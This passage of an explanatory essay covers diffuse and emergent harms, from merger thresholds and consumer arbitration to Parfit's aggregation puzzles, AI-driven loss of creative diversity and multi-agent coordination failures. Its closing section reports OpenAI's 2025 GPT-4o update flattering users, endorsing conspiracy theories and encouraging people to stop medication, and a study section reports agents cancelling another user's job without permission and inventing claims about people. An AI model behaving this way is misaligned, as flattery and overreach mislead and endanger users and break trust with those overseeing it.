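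Companies may respond to a reporting threshold without manipulating any price. When Congress raised the threshold in 2001, exempting deals that had once needed review, notifications fell sharply and mergers between rivals increased, as Wollmann reported in 2019. Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* objected that this did not show any harm to competition. The objection was fair, since Wollmann's study treated all companies in the same broad industry as rivals and did not measure the mergers' effects, but the dialysis study answers it for one industry.

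A company can also buy many small rivals one after another, each in a separate, genuine deal. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Roll Up Houston* describes how U.S. Anesthesia Partners acquired three more practices in Houston over seven years and did the same in Dallas and Austin. Prices rose substantially after each purchase. In 2023 the FTC sued the company and its financial backer over the whole series, the first time federal authorities had brought such a case. The purchases had initially escaped notice because they were exempt from reporting.

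A threshold based on local concentration would work better against such a buyer. Suppose a town has 20 equal clinics, and a company that owns one buys the others one at a time. The first purchase raises the concentration index by 50 points (2 × 5 × 5), the fourth by 200 and the tenth by 500, because the buyer's share grows with each purchase. Eventually a purchase would exceed the threshold, whereas a threshold based on price would exempt the tenth purchase just as it did the first.

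DaVita and Fresenius own nearly 80% of American dialysis facilities, up from less than 60% in 2005, according to *Financial Ties, Market Structure, Commercial Prices, and Medical Director Compensation in Dialysis*. Much of that growth came through large mergers that the FTC did review.

### Reporting rules in 2026

Recent federal reform has mostly concerned what companies must tell regulators about a deal, rather than which deals they must report. In February 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer notification form, citing Wollmann's research among its reasons. The US Chamber of Commerce sued, and a federal court in Texas struck the form down a year later. Paul Weiss' *FTC Seeks to Pause HSR Form Appeal Amid New Rulemaking Review* (2026) reports that companies are using the old form again and that an appeals court agreed in May to pause the FTC's appeal until the end of the year. The FTC and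 the Justice Department aimed to publish any new proposal by then.

Neither form would have revealed an exempt dialysis takeover, because companies don't file for exempt deals. Paul Weiss took the regulators' request for public comments as a sign that they might also require reporting for more deals, while simplifying it for clearly harmless ones. For now, the threshold depends on a deal's value and rises every year with the size of the economy.

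Wollmann notes that Australia made merger notification, previously voluntary, compulsory in 2026. In the United States, several states have moved faster than Congress. California, Oregon, New York and Illinois have created programmes to review health care deals. Washington has too, and it also requires broader reporting from every industry, as California and Colorado have since done.

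## Losses too small for any one person to contest

Dialysis patients had a great deal to lose from a local monopoly, but few knew that the sale might be illegal or whom to tell. By contrast, a customer who finds a wrongful $2 charge on a phone bill may know what happened and where to complain, but still sensibly do nothing because the loss is so small.

### Counting objections and adding losses

Suppose everyone knows that a plan will cost a million people $2 each and earn the planner $1.5 million. Together the people lose $2 million, so the plan does $500,000 more harm than good. Writing and filing an objection takes about an hour, which each person values at $20. Nobody objects, because anyone who did would spend $20 worth of time to save $2, and would end up $18 worse off even if the objection were certain to succeed.

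If one objection could stop the whole plan, a public-spirited person might spend $20 to save other people almost $2 million, but everyone can hope that somebody else will do it. If a successful objection recovers only the objector's own $2, even a very generous person has no reason to object. The cost of objecting works like the threshold *t* in the arithmetic of review. As long as each person loses less than $20, the planner can take almost $20 million from them without receiving a complaint.

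An official who counts complaints will approve the plan because each person's loss is too small to contest. A vote would stop the plan if voting took no effort, but it would also stop a much better one.

| Planner's gain | People's total loss | Complaints | Free vote | Gain minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million | $2 million | 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 against | –$0.5 million |
| $5 million | $2 million | 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 against | +$3 million |

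In the second case, the planner could repay everyone and still have $3 million left. Neither complaints nor votes distinguish the two plans, because both count people and ignore how much each person gains or loses. A vote can also approve a harmful plan. If a plan gives $1 each to 600,000 people and takes $2 each from 400,000, it wins 60% of the vote and leaves the whole group $200,000 worse off.

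An official can add up the losses even if nobody objects. Paying a random sample of 1,000 people $20 each to report what they would lose costs $20,000, or 1% of the $2 million total loss. Another method is to make the planner compensate everyone. A planner who would gain $1.5 million but owe $2 million will drop the plan without being told to. Both methods need somebody with the authority to impose them, and they work best when the losses are in money. Even then, the total can mislead, because $2 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

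The people affected can also pool their claims. In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and their lawyers usually cover the costs in return for a share of any winnings. A case that costs $400,000 comes to 40 cents for each of a million people, which is worth paying to recover $2.

### A $30 charge and the class action

The leading American case on whether companies can rule out such claims is the Supreme Court's *AT&T Mobility LLC v. Concepcion* (2011). AT&T charged Vincent and Liza Concepcion $30.22 in sales tax on mobile phones it had advertised as free. According to Quimbee's *AT&T Mobility, LLC v. Concepcion*, they joined a proposed class action that accused AT&T of false advertising and fraud. But their contract required arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge, and allowed customers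 to bring claims only as individuals.

California's courts refused to enforce such terms in certain consumer contracts, particularly when a company was accused of deliberately cheating large numbers of people out of small sums. The lower federal courts followed that rule, although AT&T's terms were unusually generous. The company paid the costs of any claim that wasn't frivolous, and if an arbitrator awarded a customer more than AT&T's last offer, the customer got at least $7,500. The trial judge still found that AT&T had not shown that individual arbitration would deter misconduct as well as class actions do.

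Treating the people who complain generously does little for those who don't. Suppose a company overcharges a million customers by $30 each and 1% of them complain. It can refund all 10,000 in full for $300,000 and keep the other $29.7 million.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by five votes to four. California now had to enforce arbitration agreements even if they made customers bring their complaints one by one, as SCOTUSblog's *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) explains. The Federal Arbitration Act makes these agreements binding except on grounds that would undo any contract, and the majority held that California's rule conflicted with the Act's purposes. Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* summarizes two of the majority's reasons: class proceedings sacrifice the informality and speed of arbitration, and they increase defendants' risk by allowing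 large awards without review.

Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that no rational lawyer would represent the Concepcions for a share of $30.22. He thought that most people with such small claims would not bring them without a class action. Justice Antonin Scalia's answer for the majority, quoted in ABA Journal's *The End of Consumer Class Actions?*, does not refute that prediction. He wrote that states cannot require a procedure that conflicts with the Act, even if it is desirable for other reasons.

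The argument that class arbitration is too slow is weak. Scalia cited figures showing that class arbitrations took nearly four times as long as individual ones, but *Arbitration Decision Suggests SCOTUS Majority Are Pro-Business More Than Jurisprudential Conservatives* (2011) points out that arbitrators resolve thousands of claims in that time. If a class of 1,000 people takes four times as long, each claim takes 1/250 of the time. The argument about risk is better. A wrong decision on a $30 claim costs the company $30 in an individual arbitration, but $30 million in a class arbitration with a million customers. The company would have very little chance of an appeal, so it may pay to settle a weak case.

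In 2013 the Supreme Court went further in a case much like the $2 example. Merchants accused American Express of breaking competition law. Each could recover at most about $38,500, but proving the claim required expert evidence costing several hundred thousand dollars or more. The court still enforced the ban on group claims. Four years later a federal consumer agency tried to prohibit such bans in many financial contracts, but Congress overturned its rule.

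Lawyers then found another way to pool small claims. Many companies had promised to pay most of the arbitration fees to make their terms look fair. Law firms began to recruit thousands of people online and file all their individual claims at once, a tactic known as mass arbitration. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers who said it had wrongly classed them as contractors. The company's filing fees, at $1,900 a claim, came to about $9.5 million before anyone had heard a case. Amazon received more than 75,000 demands from users of its Echo speakers, and in 2021 it dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue in court.

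Mass arbitration makes objections expensive for the planner instead of the objector. If the planner in the example had to pay $1,900 for each objection, 1,000 objections would cost it $1.9 million, more than the plan would earn. Companies owe the same fees whether the claims are good or bad, so mass arbitration also puts pressure on companies that have done nothing wrong. Arbitration organizations have reduced the fees due at the start of a mass filing, and some companies now require lawyers to bring claims in batches. In 2024 a federal appeals court found Ticketmaster's terms of this kind unfair to its customers and refused to enforce them.

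The tactic also depends on people signing up. Lawyers have good reason to advertise for clients when a law sets damages at hundreds or thousands of dollars per person. For a $2 loss, finding the client would cost more than the claim is worth. An ordinary class action avoids this problem because it usually includes everyone affected unless they opt out.

### Harms too small to feel

A loss of $2 is clearly a harm, even if it isn't worth a letter. With some other harms, it is unclear whether a single share is a harm at all. Derek Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if none of them could ever notice those effects. His best-known argument for this has two stages.

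In a thought experiment called the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers have one victim each. The victims start the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. Although the victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, he is in severe pain by the end, and his torturer has obviously done something terrible.

The torturers then change their method so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each switch is still turned a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before. But no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse, and each can say that he has hurt nobody. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as they did before.

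It is harder to explain why. One answer is that each torturer makes a thousand people's pain very slightly worse, which adds up to a great deal of suffering. This assumes that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, which many people find hard to believe. Parfit replied that denying it leads to an absurd conclusion. If pain is never worse unless the victim can tell, the pain after one turn is no worse than after none, the pain after two is no worse than after one, and so on up to a thousand. It follows that the pain after a thousand turns is no worse than at the start. (Philosophers call this a sorites paradox, after the Greek for "heap", because taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet eventually there is no heap.) Parfit concluded that pain can get worse unnoticed. Somebody might mind it slightly more without being able to report the change.

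Parfit preferred not to rely on this because of another example, in which only one torturer comes to work one day and the victims already have natural pain equal to about 500 turns of the switch. The torturer presses his button once. Parfit was inclined to think this wrong, but he knew many people who disagreed, since the man makes no noticeable difference and isn't part of a group that does. Parfit therefore preferred a principle about what people do together, under which an act that hurts nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm.

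This principle needs a way to decide which acts belong to the set. Parfit noticed that if two murderers and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a murderer. He proposed counting only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Julia Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that a torturer whose act makes no difference can deny that he belongs to the group. She notes that Parfit later admitted his tests left out the acts he wanted to condemn.

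### Whether some single act must make a difference

Shelly Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tried to explain what is wrong with such acts without appealing to groups. One of his examples is a factory with a smokestack so tall that nobody breathes more than one molecule of its poison. Thousands of similar factories together make people ill, yet each owner can seemingly say that one molecule changes nothing. Kagan thought the owners were mistaken, because in all such cases some act must make a difference, and any owner's act might be the one that does.

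Kagan's clearest illustration is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the next order, but a purchase that brings the day's total to a multiple of 25 causes the suffering of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know the total has a 1 in 25 chance of causing that suffering. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one bird per customer. The argument fails for a shopper who knows that 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The 67th purchase changes nothing, and Kagan accepted that his argument gives no reason against it.

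The torture machine looks different because it seems to have no threshold like the completed crate. Kagan asked how a victim would answer the question "are you in pain?" at each setting. With no switches on, the answer is no, and with a thousand on, it is yes. The answers must therefore change somewhere, and at that point one more switch has changed how the victim feels. The change may be tiny, with the victim perhaps reporting mild discomfort eleven times out of a hundred instead of ten. Somebody comparing the two settings directly might miss it, but it is still a difference in pain, so each torturer risks causing it.

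Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no precise point at which the pain gets worse. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) quotes her example of a meter that registers only whole kilovolts while someone raises the voltage by a billionth of a volt at a time. Near one kilovolt, a small mechanical fluctuation could change the display at any moment, so it would be wrong to credit the change to the last tiny increase. A victim's reports of pain could change in the same way. The paper answers that if we hold the fluctuations fixed, some minimum voltage must still have been necessary for the display to change, so one of the increases made the difference even if it wasn't the last.

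Later work partly supports each side. *Making a vague difference* (Gunnemyr 2024) argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a sharp threshold in every such case, as Kagan's argument requires. But the victim may be unable to perceive the threshold, so anyone who thinks that only perceptible differences matter can still deny that crossing it does harm. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (Venkatesh 2023) describes cases where Kagan's reasoning doesn't help even if he is right about pain. Under a cap on emissions like the one for sulphur dioxide, a household that uses less power leaves more permits for somebody else, so even a large saving may not reduce total emissions.

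Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. In *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016), she suggests that many people think their vote does something towards electing a candidate, without imagining that the result will depend on it. She concludes that people have a duty to avoid harmful acts such as unnecessary driving enough of the time, but not on every occasion. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argues that it isn't enough to appeal to solidarity or to being part of a group. If all that mattered were showing concern for people dying of thirst, one could hold up a banner instead of giving them water.

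These philosophers disagree about why an individual torturer should stop, but they all accept that the thousand turns together make the victims suffer. A court with authority over the whole prison could ban the machines without deciding whether any single turn hurts.

### When many small losses should not outweigh a large one

Adding losses across people is controversial. T. M. Scanlon, an American philosopher, holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and that each objection must be made on behalf of a single person. In his best-known example, a technician is receiving painful electric shocks at a television station during a World Cup match, and rescuing him at once means interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many millions are watching, because no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his.

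Most people agree about the technician, but a complete ban on adding up different people's losses has consequences that are harder to accept. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) imagines doctors who can give either one person twenty more years of life or a thousand other people five more years each. If the number of people never matters, the doctors should help the one, and the others would miss out on a total of 5,000 years. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably object.

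Alex Voorhoeve, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defends a position in between, known as limited aggregation, in which small claims add up only if each is serious enough compared with the strongest opposing claim. His test is whether a person could reasonably put avoiding the smaller harm ahead of saving a stranger's life. Enough cases of lost legs can outweigh a death, since a person may refuse to lose both legs to save a stranger. Headaches cannot, however many there are, because it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid one.

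Alastair Norcross objects that harms lie on a continuous scale from headaches to death, and there seems to be no point at which they start to count. *On the Concept of a Morally Relevant Harm* (2008) defends a version of the distinction between harms that count and harms that don't, meant to avoid this problem. The objection has some force, but it is a sorites argument, and most people still believe that heaps exist even though no single grain seems to turn a few grains into a heap.

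If limited aggregation is right, some dispersed losses should go uncontested. Suppose a $2 charge on every phone bill pays for a rescue service that saves one life a year. A government that valued a life at $10 million would approve the charge for a million customers, who pay $2 million in all, and reject it for ten million, who pay $20 million. On Voorhoeve's view, the charge is justified in both cases. If no customer thinks $2 is worth a letter of complaint, the charge stays in place, which on this view is the right result.

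The planner who gains $1.5 million has a much weaker defence, because nobody's life depends on the plan. If the planner is a company with a million equal shareholders, each gains $1.50 while each customer loses $2, so even a comparison of one person with another favours the customers. A single owner would have more at stake than any customer, but under Scanlon's theory he wouldn't necessarily be entitled to keep the money, since customers could reasonably reject a principle that allows people to take other people's property without permission.

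The view also does not excuse small losses that keep falling on the same person, because it only limits adding up losses across different people. If ten thousand plans each take $2 from the same customer, that customer loses $20,000 and has a serious complaint. Similarly, each victim of the Harmless Torturers suffers severe pain, so Scanlon can condemn the torture without adding one victim's pain to another's.

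Small risks of death are the most important exception. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics* (1987) takes up Parfit's question with the Chernobyl and Bhopal disasters in mind, where many people suffered slight effects that they supposedly could not perceive. Parfit himself set aside cases in which radiation causes cancer many years later. Nobody feels the dose, but the cancer is a grave harm whose cause is hidden.

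Air pollution is similar. The EPA expected its Good Neighbor Plan to save 1,000 lives a year. Spread over 100 million people, those deaths amount to a yearly risk of one in 100,000 each, which hardly anyone would travel to a hearing to contest. Defenders of limited aggregation disagree about how to treat such a risk. Some, such as Johann Frick, consider each person's prospects beforehand and discount the harm by its probability, which makes every individual claim small. Voorhoeve and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argue that we should decide as we would with full information. We don't know who will die, but we can be nearly sure that about a thousand people will, and each of them has as strong a claim as anyone can have.

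The second approach seems better for risks on this scale, since not knowing the victims' names doesn't make their deaths less serious. Even on Frick's approach, a risk soon stops being trivial if it recurs every year. Over fifty years, a yearly risk of one in 100,000 becomes about one in 2,000, and most people face more than one such risk. Parfit made the same point about nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million. If a hundred reactors each had a thousand parts with that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there would be a catastrophe about every ten days.

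## AI writing help that improves each text and reduces variety

The loss of variety in a collection of texts is the clearest example of an emergent harm, a category that also includes the danger from planting the same potato in every field. A single text has no variety to lose, so there may be no harm per text to multiply by the number of texts. A small yearly risk of death, by contrast, can be multiplied by the number of people who bear it.

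Suppose five people each write a short story about an adventure at sea, and readers rate the stories out of ten. The writers then try again with ideas from the same AI system.

| Writer | Plot without AI | Rating | Plot with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A mutiny | 5 | A treasure map | 7 |
| Ben | A stowaway | 6 | A treasure map | 7 |
| Chloe | A whale that follows a ship | 4 | A treasure map | 6 |
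| Dev | A chase after smugglers | 7 | A chase after smugglers | 8 |
| Ewa | A flooded lighthouse | 5 | A treasure map | 7 |

Every rating rises, and the average goes from 5.4 to 7. But the five stories make ten pairs, and the number of pairs that share a plot goes from zero to six.

A reviewer who reads only Ana's two stories will correctly say that the second is better. Reading them more closely wouldn't reveal the loss of variety, because her treasure map is a problem only because the others wrote about one too. Adding up the five reviewers' verdicts doesn't reveal it either, since the total is a gain of eight points.

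### The short-story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran a real version of this test in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They recruited 293 people in the United Kingdom through a website for research participants and randomly assigned them to three groups. Each person wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. The first group had no AI help. The second could ask GPT-4, OpenAI's latest model at the time, for one three-sentence story idea, and the third could ask for up to five. Of the writers who could ask for ideas, 88% did.

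Another 600 people then rated six stories each, at first without knowing which writers had been able to use AI. Stories by writers with access to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. With access to one idea, the gains were 5.4% and 3.7%. Writers who had done badly on a creativity test improved most, while the most creative writers gained little.

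Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by using a computer model to turn each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers that roughly represents a text's meaning. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 for identical texts and usually much lower for unrelated ones. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that range.

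Novelty ratings rose while the stories became more alike. The raters could hardly have noticed, since each read only two stories on any topic. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using the AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories if all writers use it.

In this deliberately simple experiment, writers couldn't give the AI their own instructions or discuss the story with it. A three-sentence idea might also have less influence on a novel than on an eight-sentence story. Even so, later research has mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that people who work with AI tend to be more creative but produce a less diverse set of ideas, though results varied widely between studies. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and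 GPT-4 across five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in every comparison, by 0.4 to 5.5 standard deviations.

### Similar answers from different models

Using different AI systems may restore little variety, because their answers are often similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

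These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Jiang and colleagues gave only a rough reference point, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that almost any two relevant answers look alike by that standard. It instead compares answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8.

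Some convergence remains even by this stricter standard, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer's group asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody has measured how often people given the same request would do so, so the models may be less varied than people or may repeat the cliché about as often as people do.

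The evidence that AI help makes people's work more alike doesn't depend on this dispute, because Doshi and Hauser had a human comparison group. It is unclear how much people would gain by switching to a different AI system.

### The range of topics in science

Scientists have used AI for decades, mostly to analyse data. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model identified about 311,000 of them as using AI, and experts who checked a sample mostly agreed.

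Researchers who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by turning the papers into embeddings and measuring how wide an area a sample of them covered. Papers that used AI covered a 4.63% smaller area. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Research that used AI seems to have concentrated where data were plentiful.

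Hao and colleagues also measured the range of work covered by each paper together with the later papers that cited it. This range was about 3.5% wider when the original paper used AI, so a reviewer who followed up one such paper at a time would have found that it led to more varied work than usual. The overall narrowing came from many papers concentrating on the same popular problems.

The study doesn't show that science as a whole is narrower than it would be without AI. Papers that used AI made up only 0.75% of the total, and they would narrow science only if they replaced broader work. The comparison is also correlational, and most of the period studied came before chatbots, although early results for the years since 2023 look similar. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on measures of novelty. Papers can be more novel individually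 and still more alike as a group, as happened with Doshi and Hauser's stories.

Less variety isn't always harmful. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that several teams working on the same problem can check one another's results and reach a practical solution sooner. But they may all try the same approach and never find a better one. Chess players face a milder version of this problem. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), Riedl and Bogert studied 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games and found that the players improved but converged on similar opening moves.

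### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which AI ideas increased variety rather than reducing it. After seeing example ideas, 844 volunteers thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre. In the comparison group, all the examples came from people, and each new answer became an example for the next few participants. Other groups saw a few or many ideas from ChatGPT mixed in. Participants who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse set of answers than the comparison group, though the answers were no more creative.

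The comparison groups may explain much of the disagreement. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers worked alone, while Ashkinaze's unaided participants read one another's ideas, and their answers grew more alike as the experiment went on. The AI ideas seem to have interrupted this copying. Ashkinaze's participants also had no part in producing the AI ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers asked the AI for a starting point and built on it.

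The loss of variety also depends on which part of the work people hand over to AI. In an experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that variety fell mostly where AI supplied the ideas. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found that an AI that asked people questions broadened their range of ideas, while one that made suggestions could narrow it, depending on the task.

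The number of people who use the AI can change the result too. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define diversity as the average difference between two texts picked at random. If a share *x* of writers use AI, the chance of picking two aided texts is *x*², the chance of two unaided texts is (1 − *x*)², and the chance of one of each is 2*x*(1 − *x*). Diversity is therefore

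*D* = (1 − *x*)²*H* + *x*²*A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*M*,

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided texts, *A* between two aided texts, and *M* between an aided text and an unaided one.

Suppose two unaided texts differ by 0.8 on average and two aided texts by 0.4. Suppose also that an aided text differs from an unaided one by 0.9, because the AI suggests things that people rarely think of.

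| Share of writers using AI | Diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.81 |
| 33% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.40 |

The first writers to use the AI add a little variety because their texts differ from everyone else's. Once more than a third of writers use it, variety falls below its original level. An official who approved the system after a trial with a tenth of the writers would have seen variety increase and had no warning of the later fall.

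In their own experiment, Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 texts for each of eight tasks under each way of working. Diversity generally fell as more people used the AI, while quality rose. The fall was steepest when users copied the AI's answer and smaller when people and AI shared the work, though even then full adoption left less variety than no AI. The formula probably doesn't explain all of Ashkinaze's result either, because high exposure to AI ideas increased diversity more than low exposure.

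### When every user has their own agent

Harm can also come from how separate AI systems interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, in four simulated settings where people had to share something scarce. It compared teams in which each user had their own agent to teams in which a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. The study covered 77 scenarios and five recent models, but did not test every model in every setting.

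In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers had more work to run overnight than their shared computing budget allowed. In another, four programmers wanted to add corrections to a piece of software before a deadline, but there was time to test only some of the corrections. Both were scored by the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. In a third, a clinic was fully booked, and an agent succeeded if it found an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebooked the patient who had to give up the slot. The table gives the results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the agents in a team could message one another.

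| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% |
| Software corrections | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked a trip together, and one person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met this request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for several reasons. With a shared computing budget, many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, one agent often had all the facts about an urgent patient, but no agent booked the appointment. In the group orders, the request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't arrived when that agent paid.

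Small changes to the rules often helped. When the system stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, Opus 5 teams met the request in 73% of the cases they had previously failed, compared with 46% when they simply tried again. In the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients raised the teams' success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. So separate agents don't have to do worse, but people setting up a real shared workspace may not know which rule it needs.

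This is a less pure example of emergent harm than the loss of variety, because a reviewer could have caught some of the agents' actions by reading one agent's record, such as cancelling another user's job without permission or inventing claims about people. The patient who missed an appointment would also notice. The settings were simulations that the researchers designed to create conflicts, and AI judges decided which claims were invented. Nobody had checked those judges' decisions against human judgments, but the main scores didn't rely on them.

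*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) provides a cleaner example. Agents in groups of nine each chose resource A or B, and a group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. Each agent also received a random number, which was the same for everyone in a group in one version and different for each member in another. Across the 24 groups, both versions used exactly the same set of instructions, distributed differently among the groups. In one comparison, giving group members different numbers barely changed how many agents chose A overall (158 of 216, compared with 160), but it mixed the choices within groups enough for nine groups to finish all their jobs.

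A reviewer who checked every instruction would have found no difference between the two versions, and one who added up the choices would have found almost none. The outcome depended on which agents were together. The same problem can affect traffic. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning kept avoiding a road even when it was less crowded. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did.

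### What a reviewer would need

A reviewer needs a sample of the whole collection to notice a loss of variety. The sample can be small. Fifty stories make 1,225 pairs, which a computer can compare in moments. But the stories must come from many writers and answer similar requests. A company that monitors its AI system across many users' conversations could assemble such a sample, but a teacher or editor who sees only a few of the stories can't.

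The reviewer also needs a good measure of variety, and the most common one, embedding cosine similarity, can mislead. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less. They cut 20,000 comments to different lengths. The average similarity was 0.904 when they kept the first 10 words of each comment and 0.968 when they kept the first 150. That increase was eight times the change in the original study, although only the length of the comments had changed.

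Liu and Shu then replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length. This removed any real change in what people were saying, but 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. On Stack Exchange's technical question-and-answer sites, the same test reproduced all of an apparent loss of variety. The test takes little effort, and any reviewer who uses embeddings to track variety over time could run it first.

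No single number fully describes variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking a model to write as a poet who avoids clichés more than tripled one embedding-based measure of diversity and made the most common idea less dominant. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. A reviewer who cares about plots or research topics should therefore also count those directly, at least in a sample small enough for people to read.

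Finally, the reviewer needs a baseline from before people began using the AI, ideally covering several years. After accounting for text length, Liu and Shu found that conservatives and liberals on Reddit grew more alike from 2019 but stopped doing so before ChatGPT's release. Someone who compared only 2019 with 2023 might have wrongly attributed the change to ChatGPT.

New samples of how people write without AI are becoming difficult to collect. Doshi and Hauser had to exclude three writers who admitted using AI from their unaided group. Schaeffer's group tried to collect human answers to three of the requests in the Hivemind study, but didn't use the answers because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Stories and forum posts from before chatbots can still show how people wrote then, but only on the subjects they happened to write about.

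## Finding harms from chatbots by pooling reports and conversations

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within a week. The update had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, which became known only when users complained publicly after the release. Many other harms from chatbots would not cause such an outcry, so researchers and companies have looked for more systematic ways to pool users' reports and their conversations with chatbots.

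### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI builds such updates from many small changes to how it trains the model. Its staff test the changes separately, combine the promising ones and test the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent information, among other things. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users gave a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

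The combined model also generally did well in automated tests. People seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. No test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it. It later called this "the wrong call".

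The A/B test already pooled the reactions of many users. It failed because a thumbs-up records whether somebody liked an answer, and people often like flattery. A health department would have had the same problem if it had asked Schwan's customers only how the ice cream tasted. A larger A/B test would probably have given the same wrong result with more confidence.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some soon posted examples of the model endorsing conspiracy theories or encouraging people to stop taking their medication. On Sunday night OpenAI responded by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, far less than a typical investigation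 into multistate food poisoning. OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, so it didn't have to trace shipments or recall products from people's homes.

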